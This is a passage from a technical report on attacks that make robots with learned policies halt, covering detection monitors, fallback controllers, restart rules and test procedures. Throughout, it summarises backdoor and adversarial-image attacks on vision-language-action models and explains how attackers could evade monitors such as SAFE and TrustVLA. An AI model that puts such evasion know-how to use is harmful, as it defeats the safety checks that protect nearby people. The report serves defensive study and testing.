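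If the model is still reasoning when it reaches the 75-token limit, the robot has no decision. Han, Wu and Chen suggest switching to a smaller model that only outputs an action, but they did not test this. If the robot stops at the limit instead, the attacker has still halted it. Gu and colleagues describe a similar problem in AESOP, an attack on systems made of several models. With safeguards in place, the attacked system either slowed from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs a second or discarded 96.7% of its data.

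Work limits don't stop attacks that make a model halt at once, because an early end-of-sequence token or a single stop command after a false warning keeps the output well under a limit of 75 tokens. A minimum length would not solve this either, because OpenVLA emits the same number of tokens whether the arm moves or stands still, so a frozen arm can require as much computation as a working one.

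## How to tell an induced halt from a genuine one

A monitor for induced halts needs more information than response times and computation. It must also handle halts that no attacker caused, which will be nearly all halts in most workplaces.

### Ordinary causes of a halt

Besides finished tasks, real hazards and broken parts, weaknesses in a learned policy's training can stall a robot. Such a stall counts as a genuine halt because it results from a fault in the robot, not from an attack.

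One weakness comes from pauses in the training data. Engineers often train an arm's policy on recordings of a person steering the arm by remote control. Suppose the person hesitates for two seconds before grasping a cup. At 50 actions a second, the recording contains 100 examples of the arm staying still at that view, and perhaps one of it starting to move. A policy that receives only the current image has no record of how long the arm has waited. If it always outputs the most likely action, the arm never moves again. If it samples actions in proportion to the examples, the arm starts moving after about two seconds on average, as the person did.

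Cars that learn to drive by imitation can stall in a similar way. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated car on recordings of an expert driver and gave the policy the car's own speed as an input. When the car in the recordings was standing still, such as at a red light, it almost always stayed still a moment later. The policy learned to link low speed with not accelerating, so the car stopped too often and had trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. To reduce it, they also trained the network to estimate the speed from the image, so that it would rely more on cues such as free road and traffic lights.

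*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a problem in which a driving model stays still whenever its speed is close to zero. An attacker who briefly stopped a car with this problem might not have to do anything more to keep it there. By the time anyone looked, the attack would be over and the model's own flaw would be keeping the car stopped.

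Robots that move among people also face the freezing robot problem, which Trautman and Krause described in 2010. According to the original definition, quoted in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024), in a dense enough crowd "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe", and the robot stops or makes unnecessary movements. *Frozone* (2020) describes robots that halt or oscillate indefinitely because their collision-avoidance software calculates that every possible velocity may lead to a collision.

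*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even perfect predictions of where each person will walk leave a robot frozen in a crowd if its planner has no model of cooperation. People in a crowd make room for one another, and a planner that doesn't account for this may find no gap.

Even a moderate crowd can stop a robot. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* cites one study in which a robot came to a complete stop at 0.55 people per square metre, or about one person for every 1.8 square metres. In another, performance was three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55. A few people could therefore stop a delivery robot on purpose by standing around it. The obstacle would be real, and the robot's sensors would record much the same data as in an ordinary crowd.

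### When no rule can separate them

The deliberate crowd is an example of a general limit. Let E be all the evidence a monitor receives about a halt, and let F be the set of evidence for which it raises a flag. Two rates describe how well the monitor works:

sensitivity = P(E ∈ F | induced halt)

false-alarm rate = P(E ∈ F | genuine halt)

If E has the same probability distribution for induced and genuine halts, these two rates are equal for every possible F. A monitor that flags 90% of induced halts then also flags 90% of genuine ones. Flagging 90% of all halts at random would work just as well, and more training data or a larger network would not help.

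What a monitor observes during induced halts and during genuine ones usually follows two partly overlapping distributions. The monitor's sensitivity (the share of induced halts it flags) can then exceed its false alarm rate (the share of genuine halts it flags) by at most d, the total variation distance between the distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate is therefore possible only if d is at least 0.85. An attacker who makes induced halts look more like genuine ones lowers d, so even the best possible monitor performs worse.

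Suppose an attacker replaces the arm's camera feed with a recording in which a hand lies next to the cup. The arm stops, and the image, joint positions and policy output all match those of a genuine halt. A monitor that receives only these inputs can't detect the attack. It also needs evidence that the attacker doesn't control, such as a reading from a light barrier in front of the table showing that no hand has crossed it.

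Wang and colleagues argue that a robot frozen by their attack, FreezeVLA, can look like one that is on standby or has finished its task, and so evade standard safety monitors. This is plausible for a monitor that checks only movement, but their experiments did not include one. FreezeVLA changes the image's pixels, so a monitor that receives the image has at least some evidence of the attack.

### Evidence that an attacker may not control

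Task progress is the easiest evidence to collect. If the cup is still on the table after a minute, the arm has not finished, whatever its policy outputs. A scale under the cup could confirm this without a camera. However, lack of progress does not show why the arm stopped, because an arm that is rightly waiting for someone to move their hand makes no progress either. An attacker could also let the arm move just fast enough to pass a progress check, or alter the camera image so that the task looks complete.

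A second sensor helps most when the robot has stopped because of something it sensed in its surroundings. If lidar shows a car 9 metres ahead and radar shows an empty road, someone may be using a laser or a mirror to create a false reading. The disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong, because some real objects reflect radar poorly. An attacker can also try to deceive both sensors, or use a real obstacle that both will detect. A second camera adds little if both cameras send their images over the same network link and the attacker has access to it.

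Physical telemetry, such as motor currents, temperatures and joint positions, is useful for identifying faults. A motor that draws a high current without turning is probably jammed. If the policy commands a movement and no current flows, the fault is probably in the drive or its power supply. But an arm frozen by an altered image holds its pose with healthy motors, as it would after finishing a task. Telemetry can therefore rule out some ordinary causes but seldom points to an attack. An attacker with access to the robot's internal messages could also forge the telemetry.

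An attack may leave traces in the input image. A monitor could slightly alter copies of the image, for example by compressing or blurring them, and check whether the policy still outputs a halt. If it doesn't, the original halt may have depended on carefully computed pixel values. Some attacks survive such changes. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested strong JPEG compression and random noise against BadVLA and INFUSE, two backdoors that respond to something in the image, and both backdoors still made every task fail. An attacker can also use an ordinary object as the trigger, which leaves nothing unusual in the pixels.

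Giving a second model the same image and instruction could help reveal an induced halt. Wang and colleagues computed each of their images for a particular model, so another model might still move the arm. An attacker who has both models can try to compute an image that freezes both, and a false but believable warning may stop both without the attacker having to compute anything.

A bigger problem in daily use is that two policies can disagree when there is no attack. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting failures in VLAs, reports success rates of 30% to 60% on unfamiliar tasks. If two policies each succeed 60% of the time and their failures are independent, exactly one succeeds in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of tasks. A monitor that treated every such disagreement as an attack would raise a flag on about half of the tasks.

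Other robots nearby can show whether the cause is local. If one delivery robot reports a blocked pavement and another has just driven along it, the first report is worth checking. If a hundred robots stop within a minute, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as a server, a software update or a power cut. A shared cause is not necessarily an attack, as the San Francisco blackout shows. Robots that run the same policy may all react to the same false sign, and an attacker can manipulate the messages robots exchange, as in the CP-FREEZER attack on vehicles that share sensor data.

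For each source of evidence, an assessor should ask what an attacker would need to control to fake it. A light barrier wired directly to the safety controller adds stronger evidence than a fourth camera on the same network as the other three.

### Monitors that detect failure

Researchers have built several runtime monitors, which check a policy while the robot works. Most detect that a task is going wrong but do not try to identify an attacker.

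Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built an early monitor for learned policies called Sentinel. It has two parts that run at the same time. The first part checks consistency. A policy that outputs action chunks plans some moments twice, once at the end of the old chunk and once at the start of the new one. Sentinel samples many chunks, measures how far the two sets of plans differ and adds up the differences over the run:

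score = Σ D(old plan, new plan).

The detector raises a flag when the score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores from successful runs. This works well if the arm behaves erratically, but a frozen policy can be consistent. If every chunk keeps the arm still, D is close to zero and the score hardly rises.

Agia and colleagues therefore added a second part, in which a vision-language model judges whether the robot is making progress, based on a video of the run, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. In simulated runs where the robot mostly failed by stalling, drifting away or confidently doing the wrong thing, the consistency check alone detected 44% of failures. Both parts together detected 93%, but raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a real robot that had to push a chair, Sentinel detected all 10 failed runs and wrongly flagged one of 10 successful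 ones.

The video is essential. When GPT-4o, one of the models used, was given only one image of a box-closing task, it classified every successful run as a failure. With the video, it correctly classified 91% of them as successes.

Sentinel's progress check was also slow because GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. A newer model may be faster, but the monitor would still have to observe the robot for a while before it could detect that the robot was stuck. Agia and colleagues consider this acceptable because failures to make progress "do not require urgent intervention". That is true for a robot stopped above an empty table, but not when harm could happen quickly, as with a car stopped in a live traffic lane. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents the same two-part design.

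*SAFE* describes a faster monitor for VLAs. A small network, trained on successful and failed runs, computes a failure score from the VLA's internal features, which are the numbers in its last layer just before it produces an action. The researchers found that the features of failing runs tend to fall in the same region even when the tasks differ, so the monitor can also work on tasks it was not trained on. It adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

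The monitor raises a flag when the score at time t exceeds a threshold calibrated on successful runs. If new successful runs resemble the calibration runs, at most a chosen share α of them will cause a false alarm. The method does not guarantee that the monitor will detect any particular share of failures, and an attacker has no reason to keep conditions similar to those in the calibration runs.

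On unfamiliar simulated tasks, the better version of the monitor had an average ROC-AUC of 78.0, meaning that a randomly chosen failed run had a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one about 78% of the time. Guessing gives 50. On OpenVLA alone, the monitor scored 73.5. Methods that look for uncertainty in OpenVLA's output tokens scored 50 to 54, and they seem especially unsuitable for detecting FreezeVLA, which makes the model highly confident in doing nothing.

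In the same tests, Sentinel's consistency check scored about 48 on π0, no better than guessing. However, the researchers sampled only 10 chunks at a time, while Agia and colleagues had used 256.

*SAFE* includes an example that resembles a freezing attack. A real Franka arm running π0-FAST froze by itself during a task, and the monitor flagged it afterwards. In two successful runs, the failure score stopped rising once the task was complete, so the monitor may be able to tell a finished task from a stall. These are individual examples, and none involved an attacker. Because the monitor depends on the same image as the policy, an attacker with white-box access could try to compute an image that freezes the arm and keeps the failure score low.

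### Monitors that detect planted triggers

TrustVLA and TMT, both from 2026, try to detect the attack itself by looking inside the model for signs that a trigger has activated a backdoor. Neither needs examples of the trigger.

Fu and colleagues found that a trigger tends to make the model's uncertainty unusually uniform across the image. In normal operation, the uncertainty varies between, say, the cup and the wall behind it. TrustVLA combines several such measurements into one score and then works in three steps:

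1. It compares the score with a threshold calibrated on normal runs in the same setting.
2. If the score is too high, it covers small regions of the image, each at most about 6% of the total, and looks for one whose removal brings the score back to normal.
3. It fills in that region from the surrounding image and passes the result to the policy. If it finds no such region, it goes into a fail-safe mode.

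In simulation, TrustVLA detected BadVLA in 1,989 of 2,000 runs and INFUSE in all 2,000. It gave no false alarms in 2,000 normal runs for each. On a real arm with a BadVLA backdoor, the trigger reduced success to 1 of 30 attempts on each of two tasks. With TrustVLA, the arm succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts on one task and 24 of 30 on the other.

Neither backdoor is a freezing attack. TrustVLA might detect a trigger that locks the arm in one pose, but FreezeVLA changes pixels across the whole image, so covering a small region would probably not restore normal behaviour. If the monitor detected the attack at all, it would then go into its fail-safe mode. If that mode stops the robot, the attacker has still succeeded in halting it.

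Fu and colleagues ran a small check in which they trained a backdoor to imitate normal internal activity. TrustVLA still detected it in all 50 runs at each of two settings. This is encouraging, but an attacker could try many more settings, and Fu and colleagues do not claim that TrustVLA can withstand attackers who adapt to it.

*TMT* builds its monitor from two small networks trained only on normal runs. One learns what the inputs to the VLA's main network usually look like, and the other predicts how the internal numbers change from one layer to the next. The monitor flags a run when either network's error is large. *TMT* trains the monitor on three simulated tasks and tests it on seven others. The table shows the percentage of triggered runs each monitor detected, then the percentage of normal runs it wrongly flagged.

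| Monitor | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TMT | 100 / 0.6 | 83.4 / 8.6 | 73.6 / 0 |
| TrustVLA | 100 / 0.6 | 18.0 / 50.9 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
| FIPER, a failure detector | 0 / 1.7 | 5.1 / 1.1 | 26.0 / 0 |
| LogpZO, a failure detector | 0 / 2.9 | 0.3 / 41.4 | 10.0 / 40.0 |

TrustVLA flagged normal runs of the GoBA model more often than triggered ones. GoBA makes the robot carry out a different task smoothly, so little about its movement looks wrong. FIPER and LogpZO, which look for unusual behaviour, also missed most of the attacks. TMT's developers ran the comparison and had to adapt the other methods, so those methods might do better in an independent test.

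The monitors performed much better when they were trained on normal runs of all the tasks. LogpZO then detected 99.6% of GoBA runs with a false alarm rate of 11.6%, and FIPER detected every DropVLA run with a false alarm rate of 6.9%. An assessor should therefore ask whether the monitor's training covered the tasks the robot does.

TMT chooses which pair of layers to watch only after its first network has flagged an attack on a familiar task and a further check has confirmed it. This choice matters on unfamiliar tasks, where TMT detected 73.6% of DropVLA runs with its second network but only 15.2% without it. A robot that meets its first attack on an unfamiliar task may therefore have little protection.

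There are no published results on freezing attacks for any of these four monitors (Sentinel, SAFE, TrustVLA and TMT). Sentinel has the best evidence on ordinary stalls, but it would flag a robot waiting for a person just as it would flag one under attack.

### Ten attacks among 10,000 halts

If attacks are rare, most of the halts that even a good detector flags as induced will be genuine. For example, if a fleet halts 10,000 times and an attacker caused 10 of those halts, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 9 induced halts and about 500 genuine ones.

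| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Induced halts | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Genuine halts | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| All halts | about 509 | about 9,491 | 10,000 |

Attacks caused only 9 of the 509 flagged halts, or 1.8%. The flags are still useful to an investigator, who can check 509 halts instead of 10,000 and find nine of the ten attacks. At five minutes per halt, this takes about 42 hours instead of more than 800.

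Flags are a poor reason to restart the robot automatically. A rule that did so every time would override about 500 genuine halts to undo nine attacks. If a person was in the way in one in ten of those genuine halts, the rule would send a robot towards someone 50 times. A restart can also be dangerous when the robot has stalled for no good reason. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that speeding up a car to overcome inertia can cause collisions. An attacker could also exploit the rule by making a genuine halt look like an attack, so that the robot moves when it should stay still.

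For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 9/9,990, or about 0.09%. To confirm that rate, the developers would need about 3,300 genuine halts in a row without a false alarm, because a detector that raises none in n independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. TrustVLA's 2,000 normal runs for each backdoor only support an upper limit of 0.15%, which would allow 15 false alarms for every 9 attacks found. Those runs were also ordinary simulated tasks, most of which the robot completed, so the false-alarm rate for genuine halts could be higher.

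Combining evidence helps. If a second detector has the same two rates and its errors are independent of the first's, the halts that both flag will include about 8 induced and 25 genuine ones, so about a quarter of the joint flags will be correct. But the errors may well not be independent, because unusual lighting or a single altered image could mislead both detectors.

The result also depends on how common attacks are. If an attacker causes one halt in ten, the same single detector flags 900 induced halts and 450 genuine ones, so two thirds of its flags are correct. A sudden cluster of halts at one junction might be more suspicious than the same number spread over a city.

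### What logs can settle afterwards

An investigator has more time than a monitor and can run experiments on the recorded data. If the logs contain the exact image, instruction and policy version, the investigator can rerun the policy and see whether it still outputs a halt. The investigator can then photograph the same scene with a trusted camera and run the policy on the new image. If the policy freezes on the recorded image but moves on the new one, the cause is probably a difference between the two images. That difference could come from an attack or from a reflection that happened to confuse the policy.

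Comparing records from different points in the robot is more conclusive. If the camera stores its own copy of each image and that copy differs from the one the policy received, something altered the image on the way. Timestamps can show whether a command arrived late or the model took too long. The original audio of a spoken warning is more useful than the transcript because it may reveal that the same recording played several times.

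To make this possible, the robot has to store the right data:

- **Uncompressed images.** Compression can erase changes as small as FreezeVLA's. An image of 320 by 256 pixels takes up about 0.25 MB, so at ten images a second a full day needs about 210 GB. The last minute before a halt needs only about 150 MB, which the robot can save whenever it stops.
- **Random numbers.** For policies such as π0.5, the investigator needs the original random numbers to repeat the decision exactly.
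- **A protected copy.** An attacker with access to the robot's computer could edit or delete the logs. A separate device that accepts new records but does not allow changes makes this harder.

Even complete logs can leave some questions open. A lidar log contains the false points that made a car brake, but the attacker may have removed the mirror that produced them before anyone arrived. If boxes at the roadside stopped the car, the log will record them correctly, but not whether someone put them there on purpose. Finding that out may take a witness or security camera footage.

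Investigators can use what they learn to remove a backdoored model, close a network connection or change the estimate of how common attacks are. These steps help with later halts, but they come too late for a colleague lying under a 15 kg part that will slip out of the gripper after 40 seconds, before anyone has copied the logs.

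## What the robot should do after a halt, and how to test it

The arm with the slipping part has 40 seconds, so its designers have to choose its response in advance. They need to decide what can stop the robot, whose stop signals it accepts, what it does after a halt and who may restart it.

### Keeping the emergency stop outside the policy

An emergency stop should work even if the policy is frozen or under an attacker's control, so the button needs its own connection to the safety controller, with no learned model in between. If the signal had to pass through the policy, the policy could misinterpret it, or never respond if frozen.

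Steinberg and Gal similarly argue that a language model alone should not decide whether a spoken warning is genuine. They recommend hardware interlocks and separate classifiers that run outside the model, but did not test either.

The drawback of a separate stop is that it has no information about the task. Even a controlled stop with the brakes on can't put down a load the arm is holding.

The software should also avoid turning every bad command into an emergency stop. In the attack by Bonaci and colleagues on the Raven II surgical robot, one command that was too fast or out of bounds halted the whole system. In some milder attacks, the software only limited the motor current, and the arm moved more slowly. A designer could go further by discarding each bad command, keeping the last safe target and stopping only after ten bad commands in a row. The Raven II's console sends about 1,000 messages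 a second, so this would delay the response to a real fault by about 10 milliseconds. An attacker could still halt the robot by sending ten bad commands in a row.

### Checking who sent a stop signal

The robot has to check where each message comes from so that it can reject forged ones. Bonaci and colleagues consider this the minimum for any robot that people control over a public network. They suggest that staff at both ends exchange a secret by phone or text message, so that it never crosses the network the attacker may be watching. They also propose a monitor that raises an alarm if two streams of commands arrive at once, as they would during this attack.

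Requiring authentication for stop commands can be dangerous. If a remote supervisor's login has expired, the robot may ignore a stop that would have saved someone. A bystander who sees a trapped colleague has no login. Anyone within reach should therefore be able to stop the robot by pressing a physical button, without identifying themselves. An attacker could press it too, but only in person and on one robot at a time, whereas a forged network message might stop a whole fleet.

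Speech is harder, because bystanders and attackers use the same microphone. A voice check before transcription would exclude a loudspeaker behind a shelf, but also a visitor who shouts a real warning. It gives no protection if the attacker controls the speech-recognition service. Steinberg and Gal regard this as the most scalable route, because one service can supply many robots. Filtering out words such as "stop" would block every genuine spoken command to stop as well as the attack.

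Designers could instead let unverified speech only slow the robot, to a speed and force at which contact does no harm, while a separate sensor checks whether anyone is in the way. If the robot works at a third of its normal speed during these checks, false warnings that keep it slow for a tenth of the shift would reduce its output by about 7%. An attacker who plays warnings all day would reduce it by two thirds. This idea is still untested, and slowing down would not be enough for someone whose hand the robot has already trapped.

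### Choosing a response for each phase of the task

No single response suits every halt, because each one can do harm in the wrong situation.

| Response | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Simple, and causes no new movement | Keeps a trapped person trapped; grip or battery may run out |
| Retreat | Moves the tool away from people and machines | The path may no longer be clear |
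| Release | Frees a person or an object | Drops a load, or reopens a bleeding vessel |
| Pull over | Takes a vehicle out of traffic | Needs working sensors and a free roadside |
| Hand over to a person | Brings in judgement the robot lacks | Takes time, and nobody may be available |

The right response to a halt can change within seconds. Suppose an arm takes hot parts out of a press and carries them to a bench. If it halts with its gripper inside the press, it should retreat, because the press may close. If it halts over an empty floor, it can hold the part where it is. If it halts over a walkway, it should continue to the bench slowly, along a fixed path and with limited force.

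The fallback controller must identify which phase of the task the arm is in, and it should do so without relying on the policy. Otherwise, an attacker who made the policy treat the task as finished could also make the controller select the wrong response. Joint positions and the weight in the gripper are often enough to identify the phase.

Holding position also needs a time limit because batteries run out, as Trock reported of robotaxis in San Francisco's July 2026 traffic jam. If a safer response is available, the robot should switch to it while it still has enough energy.

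### What a watchdog notices

A robot's halt must be detected before the robot can respond to it. A watchdog detects a halt by checking for a regular signal that stops when the robot's software does. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes the watchdog in the Raven II. The control software sends a periodic signal to a separate safety processor, which puts the robot into its emergency-stop state as soon as the signal disappears.

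The time-out has to be longer than the longest normal gap between signals, but short enough to leave time for the response:

longest normal gap < time-out < time to harm − time the response takes.

The tank overflows 50 seconds after the arm stops, so a fallback controller that needs 10 seconds to close the valve has to start within 40 seconds. If the policy's commands normally arrive at most half a second apart, a 2-second time-out should not trigger during normal operation and still starts the controller well before the 40-second limit.

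This watchdog catches a crashed program or a broken cable. It would miss FreezeVLA, because commands to do nothing keep arriving on time. To catch this kind of attack, the designer can add a timer that restarts only when the robot makes progress, such as when a sensor detects that the valve has turned. If the valve should be closing but hasn't moved for 20 seconds, the fallback controller takes over.

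The progress timer also runs out when the arm is rightly waiting for someone to move their hand, so the fallback controller has to check for a hand before it touches the valve. Even with authentication, an attacker can set off either timer, for example by blocking messages.

### How a simple controller takes over

The Simplex architecture combines the monitor with a backup controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. A high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the system, and the monitor switches to the simple, safe backup when necessary. In a robot with a learned policy, the policy is the high-performance controller.

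The safe controller, unlike the main controller, doesn't have to be able to do the robot's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. For the arm with the slipping part, a controller that can only lower the part onto a nearby bench would be enough. Engineers can prove that such a controller is safe within stated limits, such as a maximum load, but they could hardly do the same for a VLA.

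The safe action isn't always to stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its safety controller rolls the wings level and pulls up.

### Switching while there is still time

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines a set of recoverable states, R, and its proof covers only those starting points. If the safe controller takes over in one of these states, the system stays within its safety limits from then on. If it takes over outside R, it may fail to keep the system within those limits.

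The monitor checks the state at intervals, so it has to switch a little before the system leaves R. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule. The designer shrinks R by a margin

m = (fastest possible change of the state) × (time between checks),

and the monitor switches when the state leaves the smaller set.

Suppose the safe controller takes 10 seconds to lower the 15 kg part onto the bench. The part slips 1 mm a second, so the state is recoverable only while at least 10 mm of grip remains. If the monitor checks every 2 seconds, the margin is 2 mm, and it should switch to the safe controller when 12 mm remains. If the arm froze with 40 mm of grip, that is 28 seconds after the freeze. Waiting for a supervisor who needs 30 seconds to notice the halt and decide what to do would use up the whole margin. If the part slipped twice as fast, the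 safe controller would need 20 mm of grip and the margin would be 4 mm, so the monitor should switch after only 8 seconds.

Vehicles need a similar calculation for the traffic around them. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the monitor calculates which positions the vehicle could reach over a short period. It assumes the other vehicle keeps its speed and direction. If their paths can meet, the safety controller takes over.

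This could help the delivery robot that freezes in the road, but only if the monitor predicts far enough ahead. The robot needs 1.5 seconds to roll clear of the van, so a monitor that predicts 1 second ahead would detect the collision half a second too late. Predicting 3 seconds ahead would leave enough time, but the robot would also switch more often for vans that would have braked or turned.

The margin depends on the machine and its surroundings, so no general switching rule will work unchanged on every robot. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* notes that engineers have to design the rule for each use case.

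### What the proof leaves out

According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. Its guarantee assumes that the monitor has the arm's true state. If the monitor estimates the grip from the same camera feed the attacker has altered, it may keep reading 40 mm until the part falls. The proof would still be correct, but it would apply to a state the arm isn't in. A slip sensor in the gripper, wired directly to the monitor, removes this particular weakness.

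Engineers disagree about how much of the arrangement they have to verify. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, one school requires extensive verification of the safety controller, the monitor and the switching logic, while another does not assume that the safety controller has been verified. For freezing attacks, the stricter approach looks better, because an unverified safety controller might be another learned policy, and the same altered image could freeze both policies.

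Evidence that an outside layer helps a robot with a modern AI system comes mainly from simulation. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts policy checks, monitoring, recovery and human override in software separate from the agent that plans the work. Across 1,000 randomised trials, this layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, it reduced the share of unsafe runs that continued from 100% to 22.2%. The trials tested forbidden or unsafe actions, not induced halts.

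### Defences that an attacker can set off

Every monitor that stops the robot gives an attacker another way to stop it. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) demonstrates this with certifiers, programs that try to prove that no small change to an input could change a neural network's answer. If a certifier can't find a proof, the network abstains and a fallback takes over.

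The researchers planted a trigger in the network by adding 1% of poisoned data to its training. The trigger lowered the share of predictions the certifier could prove by up to 95 percentage points. The certifier never gave a false proof, but it sent most cases to the fallback. If that fallback were a team of people staffed for 3% of cases, they might suddenly face 98%.

These experiments involved classifiers, but the same thing happened to the Raven II. Bonaci and colleagues write that the emergency stop is beneficial in normal use but also useful to an attacker, and they don't resolve this tension.

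If the robot overrides suspicious stops, an attacker can make a real hazard look suspicious so that the robot keeps moving. As long as genuine and induced halts call for different responses, an attacker gains by making the robot confuse them. Designers therefore need a response that does little harm in either case.

For example, a robot may be lifting a patient when a voice warns that a visitor's sleeve is caught in the strap. The table gives illustrative costs of the harm in euros.

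| Response | Sleeve really caught | False warning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep lifting | 100,000 | 0 |
| Hold the patient in the air | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Lower slowly, and pause on contact | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the robot can only lift or hold, it matters a great deal whether the warning is true, because a robot that always holds does 20,000 euros' worth of avoidable harm at every false warning. If it can also lower the patient slowly, knowing whether the warning is true would save at most 1,000 euros. The designers can then spend less effort on a detector that would probably make mistakes anyway.

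The attacker can still keep the patient out of the chair, because the robot lowers the patient at every false warning. Someone has to find the loudspeaker, but they can do that while the patient is lying safely in bed.

In some tasks, the robot has no safe response. A car on a bridge without a hard shoulder is in danger if it stops, but it endangers other people if it drives on with unreliable sensors. In that case, the designers have to reduce the chance of a halt, for example by adding independent sensors, or keep the car off that road.

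### Who may restart the robot

A restart deserves as much care as a stop, because people may be close to the robot when it begins to move. Under ISO 13850, releasing an emergency-stop button must not by itself restart the machine. The Raven II has a physical start button that someone must press before the robot initialises and becomes ready for the surgeon, according to *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*.

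A local restart button prevents a remote attacker from restarting the robot and puts a person next to it who can check the area. It is much less useful for a robotaxi in the middle lane of a motorway, where nobody should be standing. There, a remote operator may have to authorise a single movement to the roadside, which the fallback controller carries out. The rest of the trip can wait until the robotaxi has been properly inspected.

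A robot can reasonably restart automatically when it has identified why it stopped and an independent sensor confirms that the cause is gone. For example, a mobile robot that waited for a pedestrian can drive on once its scanner shows a clear path. The robot should never rely only on the policy that froze to determine whether that policy is fit to continue.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that, in the traditional Simplex arrangement, the safe controller stays in charge permanently after a switch. This is cautious, but it lets an attacker end the robot's work by triggering a single switch. Phan and colleagues add a way to return control to the neural controller and retrain it after it has proposed an unsafe action. They applied the method to a rover among obstacles and to an artificial pancreas. Retraining during an attack is risky because the robot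 would be learning from inputs the attacker may have chosen.

Limiting restarts is a sensible compromise. For example, after two unexplained halts in an hour, the robot could stay under its fallback controller until someone has checked the logs. An attacker could then take the robot out of service with two attacks, but repeated resets didn't help on the Raven II either.

### When many robots need help at once

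Handing over to a person works only if one is free. If N robots halt together and s assistants need h minutes for each, the last robot waits about

N × h / s minutes.

Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that the company has more than 800 cars in the Bay Area. If 800 cars requested help at once and each request took one of Waymo's roughly 70 remote staff a minute, the last car would wait more than 11 minutes, even if no cars in other cities needed help. Waymo would need 400 remote staff to answer all 800 requests within 2 minutes.

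Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, the Cyprus Mail reported in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Extra staff would shorten the queue for remote help, but they would be idle most of the time. Even 400 people could not help a car that another vehicle will hit in 4 seconds.

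The robot should therefore get to a place where it can wait, and only then depend on remote help. Operators should first answer the requests where harm could come soonest, so that a car blocking a fire engine doesn't wait behind hundreds of harmless ones. Mass Transit reports that during the December 2025 blackout, San Francisco's mayor passed on the locations of stuck cars in five text messages over three hours. Dispatchers need a faster way to move a car to the front of the queue, and the operator has to authenticate their requests, or an attacker could fill the front of the queue too.

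Limits on requests can protect the assistants, but they also turn away robots that need help. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes a comparable trade-off in a server that handles difficult inputs for small devices. During a flood of requests from fake users, a limit on total requests from unauthenticated sources cut the delay for the slowest 1% of genuine requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. However, the server then refused 52.1% of genuine unauthenticated requests, up from 2.8%. Giving every robot its own credentials would avoid part of this problem, but not if the genuine robots all ask for help at once.

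Fixing the cause of one mass halt may not prevent the next. After the blackout, Waymo changed how its cars handle dark traffic lights. But in November 2026, several of its cars got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service again, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

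### A test procedure

A test of these choices has to cover the whole robot, including its fallback controller and the people who would respond. Liu and colleagues argue that a model's reply is not enough to judge an attack, and that testers should follow the effect through to the final state of the surroundings. The following procedure does that:

1. Run whole tasks without an attack. Count every halt and note how long it lasted.
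2. Attack each route separately, over whole tasks: the camera image, objects in the scene, speech, instructions and the network. Begin some attacks at the most dangerous moment of the task.
3. Keep recording until the robot has recovered or someone has had to rescue it.
4. Mix genuine hazards into the same test runs, in random order.
5. Give the attackers a full description of the defence and repeat the attacks.
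6. Halt many robots at once, in simulation if necessary, and measure how long the last one waits for help.

The first step matters because some robots stall often enough on their own to make an attack look effective. If the robot halts in 12 of 300 tasks without an attack and in 60 of 300 with one, the attack accounts for about 16 percentage points of the 20% halt rate.

For each run, testers should record hard stops, missed deadlines, repeated movements, and any alerts or acknowledgements the robot gives instead of working. They should also record the total time without progress, how long the robot takes to return to normal work after the attack ends, and any injury or damage. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* recommends stating the fallback policy along with the outcome.

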